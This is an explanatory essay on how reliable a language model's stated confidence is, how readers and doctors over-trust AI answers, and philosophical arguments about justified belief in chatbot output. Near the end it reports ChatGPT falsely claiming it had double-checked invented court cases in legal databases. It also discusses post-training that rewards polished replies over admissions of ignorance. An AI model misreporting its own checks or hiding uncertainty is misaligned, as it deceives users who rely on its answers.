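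The method works when errors vary. If someone asks about a disease that doesn't exist, the model has learned nothing that favours one invented symptom over another, so five attempts are likely to produce different ones. But the app will still show a popular misconception that the model repeats on every attempt.

On the factual questions, the method removed 54 of the 59 errors, so most of this model's errors evidently varied. This result comes from one model with about 3 billion parameters. Larger models make fewer errors of this kind, but any they repeat would still pass the check. Their stated confidence can also be far better at separating correct answers from errors, as in the trivia test, where two newer models had AUROCs above 0.93.

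### Confidence that runs backwards

A model's stated confidence can mislead readers about whether its answer is correct. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families (OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers to five types of question.

| Type of question | Example of its subject |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | The capital of France |
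| True but implausible fact | Wombats' cube-shaped droppings |
| Plausible invention | A syndrome with a made-up name |
| Obvious invention | A treaty that never existed |
| Unknowable | What is in the next room |

Confidence was moderate on facts and highest on plausible inventions. As a predictor of correctness, it had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one usually had the higher confidence. A user who knew this could do better by trusting the less confident answers, which would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72. But the reversal probably depends on the mix of questions, because a test full of plausible inventions includes many of the errors that models state most confidently. Most studies of ordinary questions find that more confident answers are more often correct. The paper doesn't report how many questions this result is based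 on, so its precision is unknown.

Mason and Anand propose a different signal, token entropy. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but with the model's probabilities for the next token instead of the shares of repeated answers. Its average over a reply measures how widely the model spread its probabilities across possible next tokens while writing.

They tested this on 200 questions, half with known answers and half with none, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.76. Answer length alone reached 0.63, because invented answers tended to be longer, and combinations of visible features reached at most 0.70. These scores measure how well each signal identified questions that had answers, which is not quite the same as identifying correct replies.

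The study also calculated how much each signal would help someone who can check only some of the replies. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. The values in the column for random checks are calculated by assuming that checking a reply fixes any error in it.

| Share of replies checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
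| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy was the best of the three, but it failed on citations because models produced made-up references more fluently than real ones. Checking whether each cited source existed partly corrected this and raised the last percentage to 91.8%. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the signal. One figure shows higher entropy for invented answers than for facts, while the caption of another describes it as lower. Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training can't change entropy without also changing correctness, but post-training made models assign much higher probabilities to false answers, which is evidence against this. The makers of most leading models also don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

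### A theorem about two worlds

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that no one who sees only a model's text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. Their first theorem uses this question: what did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay? The argument runs as follows:

1. In world A, the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In world B, there is no such study, and an honest model should decline to answer.
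2. Call a model honest if it does the right thing with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error.
3. Assume that the model's reply depends only on the question. The question is the same in both worlds, so the probability of each reply is the same too.
4. To be honest in both worlds, the model must report the conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε and decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
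5. It can't do both at once, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. But they add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half.

With ε at 10%, the model would have to report the conclusion 90% of the time and decline 90% of the time. No model can do this, and a computer has checked the proof.

The theorem is true, but it has little bearing on readers. It shows that one fixed way of replying to a question can't suit two different worlds, which is equally true for a person who must answer without knowing which world they live in. A real model has some evidence about which world it is in, because its training text comes from the actual one. If Dr. Yamamoto had published a well-known study, that text would include references to it, and the model would have different weights. The third step assumes there is no such difference.

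Nor does the theorem compare the wording of right and wrong answers, and that comparison decides whether a reader can learn anything from the text. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after reading = odds before × P(text | right) / P(text | wrong).

The text of a reply gives some evidence of whether it is right unless the last fraction is always 1. Suppose that 75.8% of replies are right, as in the experiment, and, to invent numbers for length, that 60% of wrong replies are long but only 30% of right ones are. The fraction for a long reply is then one half, so its chance of being right falls to 61%, while a short reply's chance rises to 85%. The measured AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.70 show that the fraction was not always 1 for these models. On the short answers of Apple's model, it was close to 1.

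According to a second theorem, a grader that lacks the resources to check a confident answer during training must give it the same reward whether it is true or invented, so the reward can't teach the model when to give that answer. This is a difficulty for obscure questions, but the theorem assumes that checking takes too many resources and that the text offers no other clue to whether the answer is true.

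### How people read a model's explanation

People seem to miss much of the evidence in a model's probabilities about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well their estimates and the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones when the model explained its answers in its usual way.

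| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only a little better than chance and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models are old, and the comparison favours them somewhat because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model probabilities.

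In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether they opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although length was no guide to whether an answer was correct. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the hedge, a difference that could be due to chance.

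In the subset of cases where the hedge happened to match the model's probability, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore help readers by matching the wording to the probability, if the probability is informative. If post-training has pushed the probability close to 100% for false answers, the same method would add "I am sure" to those answers.

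Better warnings did not improve participants' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct it. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the model's answers.

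### Trust after a discovered error

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether one wrong answer makes users wary of the next. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and could change their answers.

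In the first three experiments, the researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answer to defend. During the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the fifth conversation persuaded participants.

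| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | 38% | 48% |

Persuasion was lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The figures there cover only the half of the students who had a conversation. The rest saw a one-line hint with no argument, which persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% overall.

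Participants trusted the adviser less when they found out about its errors, but four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference if they didn't find out. In the second experiment, participants who hadn't found out still rated the adviser that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often.

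Trust also started high. In the first experiment, when participants disagreed with an adviser that was right half the time, they switched to its answer 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. With an adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. After four exposed errors, 61% of participants still switched to that adviser's answer on the last question, but they were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance.

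The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants learned the correct answers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of them on the last question if its earlier answers had all been right, and 55% if half had been wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Known errors reduced trust in the model much more than trust in human advisers, partly because participants trusted the model more when it had made no errors.

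These advisers were defending assigned answers, sometimes ones they knew were false, so the persuasion rates don't measure how often ordinary errors convince people. The finding about feedback matters more for everyday use, because people who can't easily check an answer may never learn it was wrong, and so may trust the next one just as much.

### What experts notice and what they miss

The experiments also suggest that readers notice an error when it clashes with something they already believe. In the first two experiments, during the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded participants 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Participants felt confident about the early questions. On the last question, where they felt least sure, a true answer was no more persuasive than a false one.

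The main advantage experts have is that they can tell a confident error from a correct answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists judged a model's answers about research papers. They went back to the paper to see whether the model had used the right section, and one noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. A novice would have found the same sentence readable and could have missed the contradiction.

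Expertise only partly protects readers from confident errors, and the form of the answer can weaken that protection. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 patient cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different forms.

| Form of GPT-4's answer | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Change in accuracy, compared with working alone (points) |
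|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% | +5.0 |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% | +2.5 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | +12.2 |

Only the last gain is clearly more than chance. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. A list of five diagnoses may have led radiologists to stop looking for others, even though such a list looks cautious.

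Radiologists who saw GPT-4's written reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer, so the reasoning did not make errors easier to spot than no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but it did so only in comparison with the list. The advice was also slightly better with reasoning, as GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned and 15 when it didn't. The radiologists didn't seem to react to flaws in the reasoning either. They followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 91% when it was right. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per group.

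Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors' average score for diagnostic reasoning was 14 points lower than the other group's, after adjustment. If the other three cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points on average. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions.

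Experienced readers are less likely to be misled by a wrong answer, but it still happens often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest.

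Less experienced doctors can also gain the most from correct advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved their diagnoses but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Cues for readers who don't know the subject

A reader without the relevant knowledge can still notice some faults. In a small first study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants became less confident when links were broken, sources looked disreputable or ChatGPT changed its answer. But they rarely acted on their doubts, and changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers agreed with it 9 times and disagreed 4 times.

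A broken link is a useful cue because anyone can check for it, but the mere presence of a citation is a poor cue. *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the sources gave weak support.

Developers can add cues that show how uncertain a model is, but these can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several kinds. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. When the marks showed uncertainty about the relations between parts of the answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking.

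## The argument against trusting answers by their confidence

Readers often can't tell a confident error from a correct answer, so they need a policy for deciding what to believe. The simplest is trust keyed to confidence, which means believing the answers that a model gives with high confidence. The argument against this policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. High confidence justifies believing an answer only if confident answers are reliable in the circumstances of use.
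2. In some of the circumstances where people most need to rely on an answer, confident answers are not reliable.
3. The user often can't tell that those circumstances obtain.
4. Therefore, high confidence alone does not justify believing an answer in those circumstances.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 rules out an easy workaround. If users could recognise the bad circumstances, they could follow the policy everywhere else and lose little.

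### Reliable at what?

Premise 1 comes from reliabilism, a theory about what justifies a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as eyesight but not wishful thinking. The required success rate is vague, but it must be well above half. Believing whatever a model states with at least 90% confidence is also a process, so the theory applies to it.

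One can describe the same process in many ways. In an example by the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in sunshine, and each has its own success rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these descriptions the generality problem. Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose a reference class, the group of cases from which to calculate a rate.

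Suppose a pharmacist asks a model how two rarely prescribed drugs interact, and it answers with 95% confidence. The figures below are invented.

| Description of the answer | Share of such answers that are right |
|---|---|
| An answer with at least 90% confidence | 94% |
| A confident answer about medicine | 91% |
| A confident answer about how two drugs interact | 84% |
| A confident answer about how two rarely prescribed drugs interact | 55% |
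| The model's answer to this exact question | 0% or 100% |

The answer looks trustworthy under the broadest description, but little more reliable than a coin toss under the one that mentions rare drugs. The narrowest description is useless because its success rate depends only on whether the answer is true, which is what the pharmacist wants to find out.

One solution, proposed by Beebe, is to use the broadest group of questions that can't be divided into parts with different success rates. This rules out "drug interactions", because questions about rare and common drugs have different success rates. Dutant and Olsson object that such divisions may continue until calling an answer reliable means only that it is true. Their objection is especially strong for a language model set to always pick the most probable token. Such a model gives the same answer to the same question every time, so each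 question forms its own group.

Goldman later argued that people can judge a process reliable without describing it exactly. If a basketball player makes more than 80% of her shots, a friend can see that her technique is reliable without knowing how she grips the ball. But this works because she uses roughly the same technique for every shot. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that no single percentage of true statements could describe a chatbot, because the rate depends on the topic, the wording and the date. Developers also keep changing their models, so last year's record may not apply to the current model.

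*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this dependence into its definition. Reliability is the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated mix. If each task independently succeeds with probability p, then

reliability = pⁿ.

If each of the 20 citations in a lawyer's brief independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. The 95% figure would change with a different mix of tasks, so a model's reliability can only be stated for a particular use.

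The generality problem doesn't refute premise 1, but it means someone has to choose a description. A sensible choice is the narrowest description that the user can recognise and that has enough graded answers. The pharmacist knows the drugs are rare, so the 55% is the relevant figure. If nobody has graded answers about rare drugs, the pharmacist should treat the 84% as too favourable.

### Fake barns

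A generally reliable method can still fail in a particular place. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes Henry, who points out a barn to his son while driving through the countryside. Henry has excellent eyesight, and the object is a barn. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Goldman argues that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, because he would also have believed it was a barn if it had been a fake.

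A user who gets a correct, confident answer about an obscure law may be in Henry's position. If most of the model's confident answers about that law are false, the user was lucky to ask one of the few questions it gets right.

However, the case supports less than premise 1 requires. Goldman points out that Henry has the same justification whether or not the district contains fakes, though he lacks knowledge if it does. The example therefore suggests that unreliable confidence can't give a user knowledge, but leaves open whether it can justify a belief.

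In another thought experiment that counts against premise 1, a demon deceives people with false experiences exactly like our real ones. Their beliefs seem as reasonable as ours, even though their eyesight never shows them the truth. Similarly, two people might have equally good past experience with a model and see the same 95% confidence, though only one has asked about a subject on which the model fails. It seems harsh to call that person's belief unjustified. Some reliabilists reply that the deceived person is blameless but still not justified.

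The dispute matters less once users learn where a model's confidence is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who sees a red vase. A friend then tells her that the vase is white and lit by red light. Alice seems no longer justified in believing that the vase is red, even if the friend is mistaken. Philosophers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. A user who learns that models are often confidently wrong about little-known laws has a defeater for the next confident answer about such a law.

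This doubt need not apply to every answer. Goldman asks whether fake barns would undermine Henry's knowledge if the only ones were in Sweden, and suggests that people take an alternative more seriously when it is likely or close to the actual situation. A model's false answers about Saudi data protection law are a poor reason to doubt its answer that Paris is the capital of France.

Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend in a narrower form. An answer's high confidence does not justify a user in believing it if the user has good reason to think that confident answers to that kind of question are unreliable. A user who has no such reason may be justified in believing the answer and still not know that it is true.

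### Trust by default

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a traveller who asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks away. The traveller seems justified in believing this, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists conclude that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Reductionists think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable.

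Reductionists argue that default trust permits gullibility. It would justify believing an anonymous blogger if the reader had no reason for doubt. Non-reductionists can answer that people are poor at spotting false statements, so requiring evidence about each speaker would leave them with few justified beliefs. Some non-reductionists also require the hearer to stay alert for reasons to doubt.

Whether the default extends to chatbots depends partly on whether they give testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that standard theories exclude machines for three reasons. A machine doesn't intend to inform anyone, nobody can hold it responsible for what it says, and people can rely on it but can't trust it in the sense that allows for betrayal. Freiman (2023) also rejected treating a chatbot as an instrument like a thermometer,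 because people form beliefs from its sentences, not from signs they have to interpret.

Freiman's solution is a new category, "AI-testimony". To qualify, the output must express a proposition, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and the user must experience it much as they would a person's statement. Freiman defines the category as a way of obtaining knowledge and also requires the proposition to be true. Calling an answer AI-testimony therefore doesn't settle whether a user should believe it.

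A belief can be justified even without testimony. Freiman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who regards recorded train announcements as "fake testimony" but accepts that a traveller who learns they are automated still has good grounds to believe them.

The case for default trust is weaker for chatbots than for strangers, though. One defence, by Tyler Burge, is that an intelligible statement indicates a rational source, and rational sources tend towards truth. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues reply in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a chatbot's statements are intelligible without coming from a rational source. Even if default trust applies to chatbots, it is no longer justified once the user has a reason for doubt. It could justify a newcomer in believing the answer to an ordinary question, but not a lawyer who has heard about invented cases.

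### Some errors and too many errors

Premise 2 is true only if the error rate among confident answers is too high for the stakes. Examples of confident errors aren't enough to show this, because even a calibrated model makes some, and a source can be useful without being perfect.

The highest acceptable error rate is 1 minus the acceptance threshold, so it falls as errors become more harmful. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

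| Use | Cost of an error, relative to the gain from a right answer | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz | 1 | 50% |
| Choosing a restaurant | 4 | 20% |
| Citing a case in court | 250 | 0.4% |
| Giving a drug dose | 999 | 0.1% |

A model that is wrong on 5% of its confident answers is good enough for the quiz and the restaurant, but not for the court or the hospital, even if its error rate is the same on every subject. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if errors don't cluster in particular subjects.

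Confident errors cluster on certain kinds of questions, which makes the problem worse. In Alrajeh's test, more than half of the confident replies about the Saudi data protection law were wrong. But the evidence that confident errors cluster on obscure and specialist questions is much better than the evidence that they cluster on questions where mistakes do serious harm.

One might object that stakes should affect what people do, not what they believe. A nurse could reasonably believe a dose is correct if it is 95% likely to be, and still look it up before giving the drug. Someone who accepts this can still conclude that high confidence alone does not justify acting on an answer when an error would have serious consequences. That is enough to reject the policy of trusting answers by their confidence, since the purpose of the policy is to let people act without checking.

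### Warning signs that a user can recognise

A careful user isn't helpless, which is the main objection to premise 3. Many risky questions have recognisable features.

| Risk | What the user can notice | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question leads towards an answer, or asks why something is so | The user usually believes the premise |
| Obscure subject | Few books or websites cover it | How much of it the model learned |
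| Recent change | The question is about the present | Whether anything has changed |
| Outdated document | The document has an old date | Whether a later rule has replaced it |
| Popular misconception | Very little | The user may hold it too |

These features help a user recognize risky kinds of questions more than individual errors. A user who asks about a company's chief executive can't tell from the question that the executive left last month, but can notice that the question is about the present, which is a good reason to look up the answer. Premise 3 is true of misconceptions and of assumptions that the user takes for granted, but less true of obscure subjects.

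Magnus doubts that the usual ways of judging a source would help, and considers five of them:

- **Authority.** A chatbot has learned how people write about the world, not how the world is, so it can't be an authority.
- **Style.** A person who writes like a physicist has probably learned some physics. A chatbot learns the style whether or not it gets the physics right.
- **Plausibility.** Common sense can expose absurd answers but can't confirm plausible ones. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.
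- **Testing on familiar facts.** ChatGPT could describe the problem of inductive risk well and then get this closely related thesis wrong.
- **Comparing sources.** Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once.

In experiments, the visible features of short answers barely distinguished right from wrong, which supports Magnus on style. But Magnus goes too far in claiming that a chatbot's expressions of confidence are set independently of its claims. On trivia, the stated confidence of two newer models separated right answers from wrong ones well. Comparing sampled answers also helps more than Magnus allows. In one test, it removed most of the errors made by Apple's small model, though it also withheld many right answers and can't catch an error that every sample repeats.

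Testing a chatbot on familiar facts can also work if the test questions are similar to the one being asked. A few hundred graded answers about obscure theses would be strong evidence of how reliably it answers such questions, whereas a good answer about inductive risk is only weak evidence. Magnus concludes that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. A measured error rate on the relevant kind of question would be such a reason.

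Heersmink and colleagues are more concerned that users won't look for warning signs at all. They describe chatbots as transparent in the way that a cane is to a blind person, who attends to the ground and not to the cane. Chatbots are so easy to use that people focus on the task and stop examining the tool. The researchers distinguish this from a second kind of transparency, which chatbots lack, where users can see the training data or find out why a particular answer appeared. ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, almost 300 years after his death. A user who didn't know when Leonardo lived would have had no reason to question the date.

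Another argument is that models are probably reliable only on subjects that their training text covers well. Developers don't publish that text, so users can't check which subjects those are, but they can make a fair guess. For example, a town's parking rules surely appear in fewer texts than the French Revolution does. Researchers can also measure a model's accuracy on a subject without seeing the training data.

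Heersmink and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that chatbots show how confident they are in each answer. This would help where the scores are informative, but premise 2 concerns cases where they are not. Users may also come to overlook a number that appears beside every answer, as they overlook the rest of the interface.

### The charge that models are indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Magnus argues that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit in this sense, since even an instruction to answer truthfully only adds words to the text the chatbot continues. If so, a chatbot's confidence might seem useless for judging whether its answer is true.

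DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes the indifference to post-training, in which human raters tend to prefer helpful, polished replies to admissions of ignorance. DeVilling adds that calibration would not be enough. For example, a model could have 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and get 35 of them right, but state every answer as plain fact. Its internal confidence would match its accuracy, but readers would have no way to see that confidence in the answers.

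The charge of indifference doesn't establish that a model's confidence is unreliable. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, but people are right to trust its reading because heat moves the mercury. A model's confidence can be reliable if something similar connects it to the facts, and training can create such a connection. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded models for accurate confidence on mathematics problems, calibration also improved on science and trivia. DeVilling's own remedy is to reward models for matching their confidence to the evidence, which assumes that the indifference isn't permanent.

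Magnus considers a related objection. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, so text can teach a model something about what the text describes. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also covers the history of the game and Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that this other material could cause errors. This is a reason to expect errors in unusual contexts, but experiments are needed to find out how often they occur and whether the model's confidence falls when they do.

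The criticism is strongest where raters can't check the facts, because a made-up answer stated confidently can then earn as much reward as a correct one. This supports premise 2 for obscure subjects, but gives little reason to distrust confidence on subjects where training rewarded accuracy.

Even if a model's confidence is reliable, that may not be enough when it gives advice. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, argues that an AI adviser should also avoid steering users, telling them what they want to hear and claiming expertise it lacks. Löschke recommends that people treat its advice as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons, so that they keep meaningful control. This may reduce accuracy somewhat. When participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues departed from a model's answer, they were right slightly less often than the model.

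### Human experts are overconfident too

Doctors and lawyers also make confident mistakes. If such mistakes are a reason not to trust models, they might seem a reason not to trust experts either, and everyone needs experts. Both people and models show the hard-easy effect. When Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues compared chatbots with volunteers, the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate.

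The objection is right to reject a double standard, but that doesn't justify trusting answers by their confidence, because the argument against doing so applies to people too. A cardiologist's certainty about tax law is a poor reason to believe what they say about it, and patients seldom rely on a doctor's confidence alone. Following Goldman's later work on experts, Heersmink and colleagues list other evidence a layperson can use: the quality of an expert's arguments, whether other experts agree, how those experts assess the expert, the expert's record, and any interests or biases.

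A model's track record is easier to establish than a doctor's, because a company can test the model on thousands of questions in a day. But a person's abilities are more predictable from one task to another. Someone who has passed a medical exam is unlikely to invent a journal article when asked for a reference, while a model with a better exam score might. A model's record can also become out of date when its developer changes the model.

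Accountability is a reason to trust a person's answer over a chatbot's. A doctor can lose a licence for a careless answer, whereas responsibility for a chatbot's answer is spread over "many hands", as Freiman puts it. Heersmink and colleagues add that no expert can currently vouch for everything a model produces. Accountability gives an adviser a reason to check before speaking and an injured client someone to hold responsible, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

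The independence of errors may be the most important difference. Suppose two doctors each have a 2% chance of making a particular mistake, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that both make it is 0.04%. Now suppose both consult the same model, which has a 2% chance of having learned the mistake and, if it has, repeats it every time. If they accept its answer, the chance that both are wrong is 2%, or 50 times as high, and a second opinion does not protect the patient from this mistake. In practice, doctors share some errors because they learned from the same textbooks. A fair comparison would require measuring how often human experts give the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did for pairs of models.

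The best choice also depends on who else is available to answer. Someone with no access to a doctor may otherwise have to guess, so a model can be worth using even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

### An amended policy

A better policy uses confidence together with other evidence. The user accepts a confident answer without checking it only if models' past answers to that type of question were accurate enough for the stakes, and checks any other answer against an independent source. In both cases, the user also checks the question's assumptions separately.

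Magnus recounts a case that can test this policy. In 2023, a judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them had asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said it had double-checked that they were in legal databases, although it had no access to any. Suppose a lawyer today wants cases showing that a court can extend a particular deadline.

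1. **Check the premise.** A request for cases that support an extension takes for granted that such cases exist. The lawyer should first ask neutrally whether courts can extend the deadline, and confirm the answer in the text of the rule. This responds to premise 3, because it can reveal a problem that the lawyer would otherwise have missed.
2. **Choose the type of question.** The relevant record is for citations to court cases in that area of law, not for legal questions in general. This responds to premise 1. If nobody has measured the error rate, the lawyer should not assume that it is low.
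3. **Set the threshold by the stakes.** Suppose that an unchecked citation saves $20 of the lawyer's time if it is right and costs $5,000 if it is false. The threshold is 5,000 / 5,020, or 99.6%, so an answer with 95% confidence fails. This responds to premise 2. It also shows how much evidence a high threshold requires, since a tester would need about 750 correct citations in a row to be 95% sure that the model meets it.
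4. **Use an independent source.** The lawyer looks up each case in a court database and reads the passage. This accepts the conclusion of the argument, because the lawyer's belief now rests on the database and no longer on the model's confidence.

Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real was not an independent check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake by Roxanne, a driver who decides that her fuel gauge is accurate by comparing its readings with her beliefs about how full the tank is. She got those beliefs from the gauge, so the comparison could never show that it was broken. Asking a chatbot about its own answer can help, because it sometimes corrects itself, but this won't catch an error that it repeats.

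Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should use a chatbot at all. A chatbot can save time because finding a case can take much longer than checking one. If a manual search takes three hours, and a chatbot lists five cases that take ten minutes each to check, the lawyer saves about two hours even if two of the five don't exist. But the chatbot saves no time when checking takes as long as finding. For example, if its answer is that no court has ruled on the issue, the lawyer has to do the whole search anyway.

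The policy only partly addresses premise 3, because users have to recognise what type of question they are asking. A person who doesn't suspect that a rule has changed may classify a question about it as settled law and set the threshold too low. Developers could help by building in a policy such as Wagner's, which uses two thresholds to test separately whether a question is answerable and whether the answer is likely to be right. Until they do, a user who is unsure of the type should assume the question is risky and look up the answer if a mistake would have serious consequences.
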